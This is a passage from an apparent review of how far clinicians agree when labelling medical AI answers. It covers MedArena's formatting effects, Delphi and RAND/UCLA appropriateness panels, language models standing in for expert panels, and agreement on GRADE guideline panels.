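Clinicians seem to agree more when the criteria are more specific. For their Chinese test, Zheng and colleagues wrote 30 criteria for each case, many naming particular drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds. Two separate groups of physicians applied them to answers from 11 models, giving 82,500 matched decisions. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model that wrote the answers. That is mostly higher than in HealthBench, although each group also had checkers, who may have removed some careless errors. Agreement was lowest for models whose answers were often plausible but left points such as emergency thresholds or drug restrictions implicit.

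Physicians also agree fairly well when they have a correct answer in front of them. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) showed ten physicians short answers to exam-style questions with a reference answer. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. The physicians agreed much less about how difficult the questions were.

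Preference labels depend more on judgement. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to clinical questions. The reported agreement was 74% to 77%, counting two ratings as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale. By that rule, a rating of "about equal" agrees with three of the five options, and random ratings spread evenly over the scale would agree 52% of the time. Kappa, weighted so that larger disagreements count for more, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality and completeness, and 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Most of these values are only fair on the usual scale, though Feng and colleagues describe them as moderate to high. All are below the 0.47 that Lyu and colleagues reported for *ClinAlign*, even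 though the physicians were judging questions in their own specialty.

### MedArena and the effect of formatting

Clinicians who write their own questions know what those questions leave out. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where a clinician asks a question, sees answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and picks one answer, a tie or neither. By 1 November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences among 12 models. More than 84% of those who gave their credentials were physicians, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience. The clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair.

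Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of their choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may mention accuracy only when one answer is wrong, so they don't necessarily care more about detail than accuracy.

To separate style from substance, Wu and colleagues added style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + w \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)$$

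Here $r$ is the overall rating of the model that wrote the answer, $x$ describes the answer's length, headings, lists, bold text and citations, and $w$ is the weight clinicians give to each of these features. If a model wins mainly because it uses a lot of bold text, the weight on bold text accounts for that advantage and the model's rating falls.

Bold text had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.63. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise equal answer would win 65% of the time, while one with one standard deviation more lists would win 40% of the time. Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804, but length had no clear effect once the model included the other features. Length seemed to matter more to the physicians in the study by Feng and colleagues, where every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when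 its answer was the longer one, including systems that lost more often overall.

Correcting for style barely changed the model ratings overall, and the ratings before and after the correction had a correlation of 0.96. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking fell from first to third, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points but stayed near the bottom.

The rankings are stable, as Wu and colleagues report, but this is little evidence that individual labels are reliable. A ranking averages over many questions, so the effects of style can largely cancel out, whereas a reward model learns from individual pairs and can easily learn to favour bold text. Averaging can also mask disagreement between groups of raters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that crowdworkers and experts differ considerably on individual items, and that leaderboards with few models hide this. Some of the advantage of bold text may be deserved,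 because answers with more of it may also be better organised. In MedArena, only the clinician who asked the question judges each pair, so the data can't show how much of the advantage is deserved or how far clinicians agree.

### One clinician's label as a reference

Many tests of AI judges use a single clinician's label as the correct answer, which limits how well any judge can score. The physicians in *ClinAlign* agreed on about 70% of pairs. If each pair has one right label and physicians make mistakes independently at the same rate, each physician must be right about 82% of the time to produce that agreement. A perfect AI judge would then match a single physician on only 82% of pairs. A judge that was right 90% of the time would match on 75%, so the test would shrink a ten-point difference in accuracy to about six points before rounding. An AI judge that scored well above 82% would probably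 be copying the physician's habits.

Under the same assumptions, a majority of three physicians would be right 91% of the time. Philipp and colleagues found a similar benefit in practice. Kappa rose to 0.71 when they compared each physician with the consensus of the others instead of with one colleague.

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that each pair has one right label. Researchers disagree about this assumption when they debate how to handle pairs that clinicians label differently.

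### Whether to average disagreement or keep it

Researchers usually treat disagreement between raters as error and reduce it by averaging their ratings. That works when there is a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers, and an ICC of 1 means all of it does. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the average of five experts' ratings had an ICC of 0.75 to 0.94, depending on what they were rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single expert's ratings would have had an ICC of only about 0.37 to 0.76.

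Averaging doesn't always help this much. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated answers about glucose monitoring. When three ratings were averaged, the ICC was 0.59 for empathy but only 0.22 for clinical accuracy. The accuracy figure may be low partly because nearly all the answers were accurate, which would leave few real differences to detect.

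Averaging also takes more raters than it might seem, because each rater has consistent habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item in one dataset rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis took those habits into account. Having 100 physicians judge every answer would be impractical for a medical project.

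Others argue that much of the disagreement between raters is information, which is lost when their labels are averaged. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use "error" only for labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. They cite an analysis of two general preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements. They want developers to release every rater's labels.

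The strongest medical evidence for this view comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental-health messages on eight qualities. Despite a 90-minute training session, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater, a measure of agreement, was between 0.09 and 0.30. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations, suicide and self-harm.

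Agreement was lowest on whether an answer made the AI's limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, including 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that an answer had to remind the user explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which represents neither.

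Jafari and colleagues conclude that more training or discussion can't resolve such disagreements, but the disagreement over this quality looks easier to resolve. The psychiatrists disagreed 360 times about the same rule, whether the model must say that it is an AI, and a developer could decide that. Preference labels would also remove most of this disagreement, since an expert who gives nearly every answer a 2 expresses almost no preference between them.

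The evidence that the psychiatrists had three distinct clinical philosophies is weaker for the other qualities. Only three psychiatrists took part, and none rated an answer twice, so some of the differences could arise because the same person's ratings vary from one occasion to the next. Jafari and colleagues also describe the rating scale as running from worst to best but later treat high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether the strict psychiatrist considered the answers more or less dangerous.

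*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes choose an answer only because they have to, so some labels may not express a preference. Averaging such labels produces a result near 50%, and keeping them as minority opinions wrongly implies that people held those views. Allowing ties, as MedArena does, means people don't have to choose.

Averaging clinicians' judgments is appropriate when they apply the same standard to the same facts and make occasional mistakes. When they apply different but defensible standards, the developer should openly choose one or keep the labels separate. If they disagree because the question lacks information, the developer should improve the question. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, someone should look it up, because the one physician in three who objects may be the only one who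 noticed the interaction.

It is often hard to tell which of these situations applies. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards logically inconsistent labels as errors and treats disagreement about the quality of each answer as real. This removes obvious mistakes, but not those of a physician who overlooks a drug interaction and still labels consistently.

Keeping each physician's label takes little effort and preserves information that a majority label discards. A developer can still calculate the majority later. The training formula can also use a divided vote directly. If two of three physicians prefer an answer, a soft label of 2/3 trains the reward model to score it about 0.69 higher than its rival, since $\sigma(0.69)$ is 2/3. A majority label would keep pushing the scores further apart, just as a unanimous one would. The soft label still can't show whether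 the dissenting physician had a different philosophy or had spotted a dangerous interaction, so developers also need to record the reasons for a dissent.

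## How Delphi and appropriateness panels build a reference from divided experts

When clinicians simply vote on a preference pair, they don't hear each other's reasons, so a physician who rejects an answer because it omits a drug interaction can't change colleagues' minds. Medicine has established methods in which experts judge a case, learn how the others judged it, and judge it again. The best known are Delphi and a variant of it, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. A developer could use either to build a reference standard, the set of clinician judgements used to test AI labels.

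### Delphi and its consensus rule

RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s to forecast political, military and technological change. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how it works. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, and an organiser tabulates the answers and reports them to the group. The experts then answer the questions again, and the rounds continue until opinions converge or stop changing. Because the answers are anonymous, a senior colleague can't dominate as easily as in a meeting.

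Many organisers also share the experts' written reasons, which may matter more than the numbers for medical answers. Suppose seven of nine clinicians prefer the fluent answer about ibuprofen, and one of the other two writes that taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. A single vote would record a clear win for the dangerous answer, but here all nine clinicians read the warning before they rate the pair again.

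The organiser must also set a consensus rule before seeing the ratings, because someone who picks the rule afterwards can choose which items pass. In the reviews summarised in *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, the share of Delphi studies that defined consensus in advance ranged from 43% to 89%. In one of those reviews, the threshold for consensus ranged from 20% to 100% agreement. *Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention* used 75% because that was the median threshold in a sample of 100 studies.

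An international panel on spine surgery shows how much depends on the threshold. Al Barajraji, Barrit and colleagues (2025), in *Spine endoscopic surgery establishment for disc disease (Neurocore-SENSED)*, asked 77 surgeons what studies of endoscopic (keyhole) disc surgery should report. Items that at least 75% of the surgeons endorsed had strong agreement. Items with 50% to 75% went to another round, where 66% was enough for moderate agreement, and items below 50% dropped out. Of 183 items, 82 reached strong agreement and 17 reached moderate agreement, so the lower threshold made the list about a fifth longer. (When İyigün (2026), in *Discrepancies between the reported item counts and the appendices*, recounted the published items, he found 16 with moderate agreement. He also found that 17 of the rejected items were missing from the appendices.)

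The surgeons agreed unanimously that studies should report complications systematically. But only 64% endorsed reporting wrong-site surgery, in which the surgeon operates in the wrong place, so that item missed the consensus threshold by about two votes. Injury to blood vessels passed with 67%. Some surgeons may have thought wrong-site surgery too rare to list, or assumed that hospitals record it elsewhere, so the lack of consensus doesn't mean it is unimportant.

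Only 58 of the 77 surgeons finished all three rounds, and drop-outs alone can create a consensus. Suppose 45 of the 77 support an item, or 58%. If the 19 who leave are all opponents, the same 45 supporters make up 78% of the remaining 58 people, and the item passes without anyone changing their mind. Nothing suggests that this happened in the spine panel, but a developer who runs a Delphi should check how the people who left had rated the items.

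Experts can also converge for poor reasons. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), a review of 287 health studies, describes an experiment in which participants were more likely to move towards the group's opinion when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. The review also warns that some experts may side with the majority just to end the survey. Some Delphi practitioners therefore prefer to send back arguments without percentages. For preference pairs, a developer could also ask anyone who changes a rating which argument changed it.

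Schifano and Niederberger report that 81% of the studies they reviewed defined consensus as percentage agreement, but the same percentage threshold can mean different things on different rating scales. In one comparison with a 75% threshold, a nine-point scale produced the most consensus and a five-point scale the least, because the definition of agreement covered a different number of points on each scale.

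### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the appropriateness method in the 1980s to find out how often patients had operations they didn't need, or missed operations they did need. Trials rarely cover every kind of patient, so the researchers asked experts to extend the evidence to patients the trials hadn't covered. Fitch and colleagues say people often wrongly call this a consensus method, because its purpose is to detect whether experts agree, without pressing them to do so.

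The organisers start by reviewing the research, which takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists. They also write a list of clinical scenarios and define every term in it. A panel of 7 to 15 experts, traditionally nine, then rates each scenario at home from 1 (the harms of the procedure greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). For the second round, the panel meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing their own ratings and the spread of the panel's ratings. They discuss the scenarios that divided them, then individually rate every scenario again.

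The meeting helps separate real disagreement from fatigue and misunderstanding. Fitch and colleagues advise the moderator to ask whether members are thinking of different patients. In one of their examples, a heart panel split the category "negative or inconclusive stress test" in two, and the ratings for negative and inconclusive tests then differed. A panel could likewise split the ibuprofen question into one version about a patient who takes warfarin and another about a patient who takes no other medication. A Dutch panel on prostate treatment met before the first round to settle its definitions, and its members then disagreed very little in their ratings.

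The final classification depends on the median rating and a test for disagreement. The procedure counts as appropriate for that patient if the median is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If at least three of the nine members rate it 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9, the panel disagrees, and the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median. Larger panels need more members at each end to meet this test, such as four in a panel of 11 to 13.

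For a preference pair, 1 could mean that answer A is far better and 9 that answer B is far better. The table applies four rules to three sets of ratings. The last rule is an early, stricter version of the disagreement test. A nine-member panel failed it if any member gave a 1 and another gave a 9.

| Nine ratings | Median | Majority vote | 75% on one side | Usual RAND/UCLA test | Any 1 with any 9 |
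|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | B | B | B | B |
| 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 7 | B | No consensus | Disagreement | B |
| 1, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9 | 8 | B | B | B | Disagreement |

A majority vote picks B in every row. In the second row, five clinicians prefer B, three prefer A and one is neutral. The median of 7 would normally be enough for B, but the three low ratings count as disagreement under the usual test. The pair therefore has no reference label, and it would make little sense to mark an AI judge wrong for choosing A.

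The single objection in the third row doesn't change the result under the usual test. The stricter rule catches that objection but misses the split in the second row, because nobody there gave a 1. Neither rule is better for every purpose. For safety questions, a developer could use the usual test to set the label and have someone read the reasons behind any extreme rating.

Counting ratings in each third of the scale has an awkward side effect, which is that moving one rating from 3 to 4 can remove a disagreement. Fitch and colleagues describe a newer test that avoids this and works for any panel size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a limit:

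$$\text{limit} = 2.35 + 1.5 \times |5 - m|$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint between the two percentiles. The limit is lower when $m is near the middle of the scale, because a spread of ratings there is more likely to put people on opposite sides. For the second row, the percentiles are 3.8 and 7.6, so the distance is 3.8 and the midpoint is 5.7. The limit is $2.35 + 1.5 \times 0.7 = 3.4$. The distance is larger than the limit, so this pair fails the newer test too.

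A rating of 5 is also ambiguous in the original method, where it can mean either that harms and benefits are about equal or that the expert can't judge. On a preference scale, "these answers are equally good" and "I don't know this drug" should lead to different actions, so clinicians need a separate option for "can't tell".

Pairs without a label can still be useful. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) combines senior experts, a human facilitator and generative AI, and sorts results into strong, conditional, operational and divergent consensus based on the experts' reasons as well as their ratings. A conditional result could record that B is better unless the patient's doctor has already approved the combination, which would help a developer more than a bare "B" or a discarded pair.

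Panels like these are affordable for a test set but too expensive for training data. If nine physicians each spend five minutes on a pair in each of two rounds, the pair takes 90 minutes of their time, which costs $195 at $130 an hour. A reference standard of 200 pairs would cost about $39,000 before any research review or travel, and labelling 100,000 training pairs would cost nearly $20 million.

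### Whether another panel would agree

A different nine experts might have reached different conclusions. To measure how much conclusions differ between panels, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, convened three separate panels for hysterectomy and three for coronary revascularization, which restores blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or by angioplasty (widening the artery from inside). They drew the members at random from lists of experts nominated by specialty societies, and the three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios.

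| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa across three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularization is inappropriate | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Revascularization is necessary | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate | 70–88% | 0.51 |

The two kappas for inappropriate use are almost the same even though the raw agreement is very different, probably because the heart panels rarely called anything inappropriate. Agreement of 95% with a kappa of 0.52 implies that they did so for only about 5% or 6% of scenarios, so they would have agreed on most scenarios by chance. The figures for hysterectomy imply that those panels rated roughly a third of scenarios inappropriate.

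Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method is most reliable where the research evidence is strong, as it was for heart procedures. That is plausible, but these kappas for inappropriate use don't support it. The high kappa for necessary heart procedures fits the idea better, but it can't be compared with one for hysterectomy because no panel rated when a hysterectomy was necessary.

Small differences between panels can have large effects on patients. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to people who had undergone the procedures, the proportion of inappropriate cases varied by 100%, which presumably means that one panel's criteria flagged twice as many as another's. They called the method "far from perfect" and advised against using it alone to direct individual patients' care. The same caution applies to AI labels. A reference standard built by a panel can show that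 one AI judge is much better than another overall, but a single panel's verdict on a single pair is much weaker evidence.

*The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, 2012), a later review of 37 studies, was more favourable. It reported kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 when researchers repeated ratings and 0.52 to 0.83 between panels. The range between panels probably adds little new evidence, because it covers the same two procedures and nearly matches the results of Shekelle, who co-wrote the review.

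Panels are still much more dependable than individuals. *Concordance of physician ratings with the appropriate use criteria for coronary revascularization* (Chan, Brindis and colleagues, 2011) compared 85 practising cardiologists' ratings of 68 scenarios with an official panel's. The cardiologists' median rating fell in the panel's category for 84% of scenarios, but individual cardiologists' weighted kappas with the panel ranged from 0.05, barely better than chance, to 0.76. A developer who hires one cardiologist to make a reference standard could get someone from either end of that range. The group's median also hides disagreement within the group. Of the 36 scenarios that the panel called appropriate, the cardiologists' median put 34 in the same category, but the cardiologists failed the study's test of agreement among themselves on 16.

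Re-rating seems to help. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues (1996), in *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, followed a Dutch panel that rated 1,126 heart scenarios twice, and agreement rose between the rounds. Most ratings stayed the same, but there was significant movement from unclear ratings to clear ones. Individual members contradicted themselves slightly, but the panel was very consistent. This shows that the members had not simply reversed one another, but it doesn't prove that the later ratings were more accurate.

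The meeting is the hardest part to arrange, and researchers have tried doing without it. For both of the procedures that Shekelle and colleagues studied, a fourth panel worked entirely by mail. Such a panel should fairly be judged by whether it matches the in-person panels as closely as they match one another. Before relying on remote labelling, a developer can test it the same way, with one group of clinicians who meet and another who only exchange written reasons.

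### Who sits on the panel

Experts tend to favour the procedures they perform. In *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (2001), Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues describe a panel of 13 heart surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries. The surgeons rated angioplasty, which cardiologists perform, 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery, which surgeons perform, 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. A one-point shift can move a median from 6 to 7, which changes the rating from uncertain to appropriate.

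Nationality mattered less. Spanish members rated angioplasty higher for three of four conditions, but not bypass surgery, and ratings from the other countries' members showed no pattern. With 13 people from five countries, the study could easily have missed a real difference. All five countries were wealthy and European, so the study provides little evidence on whether a panel in Boston can judge answers for a clinic in Rwanda.

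Fitch and colleagues recommend mixing specialties, partly because panels from a single specialty rate more procedures as appropriate. A panel's membership is most likely to affect a preference label when two answers recommend different treatments, such as when one sends a patient with back pain to a surgeon and the other to a physiotherapist. Mixing specialties makes the label less one-sided, but it also makes agreement harder to reach. Reporting only how often the panel agreed would therefore make a single-specialty panel look better than a mixed one.

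### Agreement and truth

A panel can agree and be wrong, so researchers have looked for outside evidence. The best example is carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery in the neck. When a panel rated it in 1984, only one randomised trial existed. Six more followed over the next 14 years, and according to Fitch and colleagues, these trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none.

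That record is impressive, but the 44 scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and the trials did not test the rest. Other evidence shows that, among patients who met a panel's criteria for a necessary heart procedure, those who had it were less likely to die than those who didn't, after adjustment for other differences. But doctors did not assign treatment at random, so sicker patients may have gone without the procedure for reasons the adjustment did not capture.

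Panel labels also become outdated, because experts can use only the evidence they have when they meet. A reference standard therefore needs a date and a way to reopen individual pairs. If a regulator adds a warning about a drug next year, a unanimous label from this year may be wrong, and an AI judge that follows the new warning will be marked wrong.

### Panels made of models

Because panels are expensive, developers have an incentive to replace the experts with language models. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a complete method for doing this when estimating risks. A language model plays several experts, each with a different persona, and another instance acts as mediator. Each simulated expert reads the same evidence, gives an estimate with a written rationale, sees anonymised feedback on the group's estimates and then revises its own. After the last round, the estimates are combined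 into one figure.

Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, where the models did not see one another's answers or revise their own. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 the questions from an earlier Delphi study, in which 24 experts had predicted how AI would change pathology by 2030. The experts had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions (78%). The researchers asked each model five times at each of three temperatures, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

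Every combination of model and temperature reached consensus more often than the experts, on 83% to 100% of questions. Llama 3 at temperature 0 reached it on all 180, as expected, because that setting makes a model give nearly the same answer each time. The models also reached consensus on 33 to 39 of the 39 questions on which the experts had not, so they failed to identify most of the questions that divide experts.

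Pantanowitz and colleagues also found that raising the temperature reduced the number of questions on which models differed significantly from the experts. They attribute this to greater creativity. A simpler explanation is that a statistical difference is harder to detect with five scattered answers than with five identical ones. GPT-4o's median rating matched the experts' on 46.1% of questions at temperature 0 and 46.7% at 0.7, so its answers barely moved closer to theirs. These answers date from 2024, but the same statistical problem would apply to newer models.

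### Why five samples are not five experts

Averaging works because different people make different mistakes. If one rater's error has variance $v$, the average of $n$ raters with independent errors has an error variance of $v/n$. If each pair of raters has errors with correlation $r$, the variance is larger, at $v(1+(n-1)r)/n$. Comparing the two formulas gives the effective number of raters, which is how many independent raters would do equally well:

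$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Five samples with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.9)$, or about 1.1 independent raters. A thousand samples would still be equivalent to about 1.1, because the total can never exceed $1/r$, where $r$ is the correlation. Repeated sampling removes the randomness in a model's answers but not the mistakes it makes every time.

The 0.9 is an assumption, but the evidence suggests a single model's answers vary little. İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, asked three models the same 40 questions three times each. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.87 and 0.94. Alpha includes agreement on correct answers as well as shared errors, so it isn't the same as $r$, which may be lower. Even at a correlation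 of 0.8, five samples would be equivalent to only 1.2 independent raters.

Clinicians share errors too, because they learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. If nine physicians' errors had a correlation of 0.2, the group would provide about as much information as 3.5 independent raters. Panels try to lower that correlation by mixing specialties and hospitals. Personas are meant to do the same for models, but a "cautious pharmacist" and a "busy family doctor" drawn from the same model have the same knowledge gaps, so both may overlook the same drug interaction.

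Giving models different starting opinions doesn't reproduce human disagreement either. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used models to replay 100 human groups' discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each model started with the answer one participant had held before the discussion. In the two fairest comparisons, the model groups reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups, and their consensus did not indicate whether they were right.

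Human consensus was hard to define. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message, and the human consensus rate ranged from 24% to 57% depending on how Shao scored the groups. The puzzle also had little to do with medicine. Despite these limits, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about studies that count quick agreement as success. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes several experiments in which models helped panels reach agreement faster, which saves time but can hide important disagreements.

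Using models from different companies should reduce the correlation more than using personas does, and developers already combine such models into juries of LLM judges. This helps less when the models make similar errors, and comparisons with published medical consensus suggest that their errors can be very similar.

### Models against published consensus

In *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models whether they agreed with 31 statements about using weight-loss drugs alongside obesity surgery. An international expert panel had already accepted all 31. Overall concordance was 93%, which the researchers took as support for the panel's conclusions. But a program that always answered "AGREE" would have scored 100%. A proper test would have included statements that the experts rejected.

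The researchers also report a kappa of 0.81 among the models, which doesn't fit their results. The models were unanimous on 29 statements, and the percentages for the other two imply about three dissenting votes. With so few dissents, chance agreement is about 98%, and kappa comes to roughly 0.06. The models almost always gave the same answers, but kappa can't show that they were responding to the content of the statements. On whether weight-loss drugs improve the results of endoscopic treatment, 74% of the experts and all 11 models agreed, although the models mostly cited small studies and narrative reviews. Kermansaravi and colleagues sensibly decline to treat the models as 11 independent samples, and they note that agreement with experts may only reflect overlapping sources.

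The spine consensus allows a better test because it includes items that the surgeons rejected. In January 2026, İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues gave 166 of its items to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the surgeons, with rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71. They were much worse at identifying which items had reached consensus, placing only about 51% in the right category.

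Most of the models' errors came from endorsing too many items. The models chose one of the top two ratings for 81% to 96% of items. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half the surgeons had supported, while only one item showed the opposite pattern. The 17 items missing from the published appendices had all failed to reach consensus, so the test probably overstates the models' accuracy. If the models had endorsed all 17, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%.

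The wording of the prompt explains part of this. When the researchers required the models to reply with a single digit and told them not to decline, the share of top ratings fell by 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15 for Gemini 3 Pro, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Endorsing more items isn't always a mistake, as İyigün and colleagues acknowledge. A model that endorses reporting every serious complication may reflect a better policy than the surgeons' ratings do. But a developer can't use models that endorse nearly every item to find out where experts are divided.

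Models can also agree with one another while disagreeing with physicians, so their agreement alone doesn't show that they are dependable. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues gave five physicians and three models 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, such as whether an ambulance crew should take a man with chest pain to hospital against his wishes. Kappa was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models. Kappa between each model and the physicians' majority answer was 0 for Gemini, 0.14 for LLaMA and 0.32 for ChatGPT.

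Mugu and colleagues then revised the prompts until they could reduce the differences no further, and kappa with the physicians rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. Because they revised and tested the prompts on the same 44 cases, the result shows only that prompts can fit a panel's known answers, and the models may not match the panel on new cases. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old to hospital with a broken elbow that needed non-urgent surgery. Gemini first answered that the surgeon could proceed. The researchers then had ChatGPT refine the question. ChatGPT changed it to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", which named the issue missing from Gemini's first answer, and Gemini answered no.

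## What studies of guideline panels show about expert judgement

Unlike RAND/UCLA panels, guideline panels have to turn their ratings into advice for doctors. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that more than 100 professional organisations endorse, including the World Health Organization (WHO). Researchers have surveyed these panels and recorded their meetings, which makes it possible to compare members' individual views with the group's decisions.

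### How GRADE works

A panel starts with a narrow question, such as whether adults on warfarin who have a sore knee should take ibuprofen or paracetamol. A review team collects the studies, and the panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Members then judge whether the benefits outweigh the harms, how much patients differ in what they value, and what resources the treatment needs. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) treats resources as secondary when the advice is for an individual patient.

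The resulting recommendation has a direction (for or against) and a strength (strong or weak). A strong recommendation means that all or almost all informed patients would make the same choice. A weak, or conditional, recommendation means that most would but a substantial number wouldn't. Guyatt and colleagues advise panels to make strong recommendations only when the benefits clearly outweigh the harms, and generally only when certainty is high or moderate.

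Two experts can therefore agree that patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen but disagree about whether that advice should apply to nearly everyone.

### Agreement on direction and on strength

*GRADE guidelines system is reproducible when instructions are clearly operationalized* (Kumar, Miladinovic and colleagues, 2016) measured agreement on each of these judgements separately. The 18 members of an American panel were deciding when to give platelet transfusions. They had little experience of GRADE and received two one-hour lectures on it.

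| Judgement | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| For or against | 0.74 | 0.33–0.91 |
| Quality of evidence | 0.68 | 0.54–0.84 |
| Patients' values and preferences | 0.44 | 0.31–0.56 |
| Balance of benefits and harms | 0.40 | 0.25–0.57 |
| Strong or weak | 0.39 | 0.18–0.68 |
| Use of resources | 0.28 | 0.12–0.42 |

Members seem to have agreed much better on direction than on strength, but those two intervals overlap a lot, so the gap could be partly chance. The gap in agreement between quality of evidence and use of resources is less likely to be due to chance because the intervals don't overlap. Kumar and colleagues think agreement was better where GRADE gives more detailed instructions. Another possible reason is that members had all read the same summary of the studies but had to rely more on their own experience to judge costs or what patients want.

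*Structured decision-making drives guidelines panels’ recommendations ‘for’ but not ‘against’ health interventions*, by Djulbegovic, Reljic and colleagues, covers eight panels that the American Society of Hematology convened in 2016 and 2017, mostly on blood clots. Each panel met for two days. During the meeting or shortly afterwards, 96 members recorded their own judgements in a survey, and the researchers compared these judgements with their panel's decisions.

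Agreement between individual members and their group on the strength of recommendations, measured by kappa, ranged from about zero to 0.64, with a pooled value of 0.30. (The paper's abstract gives the lowest value as −0.01 and its chart gives 0.01, but either is no better than chance.) Many members privately disagreed with the recommendation their group issued, even after they had just spent up to 26 hours discussing the evidence together.

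Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest that some members may have gone along with the group. They also note that fewer than 2% reported any pressure to conform, but this is weak reassurance because, according to the published questionnaire, members answered that question before the meeting, when they could only have reported pressure they expected. The low agreement may also have arisen because some decisions were close calls, or because members had different views about patients' values that they never voiced, since only about 1% of the discussion was about those values.

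### Votes for and votes against

In the haematology panels, stronger evidence made members more willing to give strong recommendations for a treatment but not against one, though it should do both. When members recommended a treatment, each step up in the certainty of the evidence, such as from low to moderate, multiplied the odds of a strong recommendation over a weak one by 3.6. A member with a 50% chance of making a strong recommendation at one level would have a 78% chance at the next. When members recommended against a treatment, the odds ratio was 0.98, so certainty had no detectable effect. The intervals around the two ratios don't overlap, which makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

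One possible cause is "yes" bias, the tendency to accept a positive statement more readily than a negative one. Rejecting a treatment may also be harder because panel members have to combine high confidence in the evidence with a low opinion of the treatment, often late in a long day. Some questions also asked members to vote against a treatment but didn't state the alternative.

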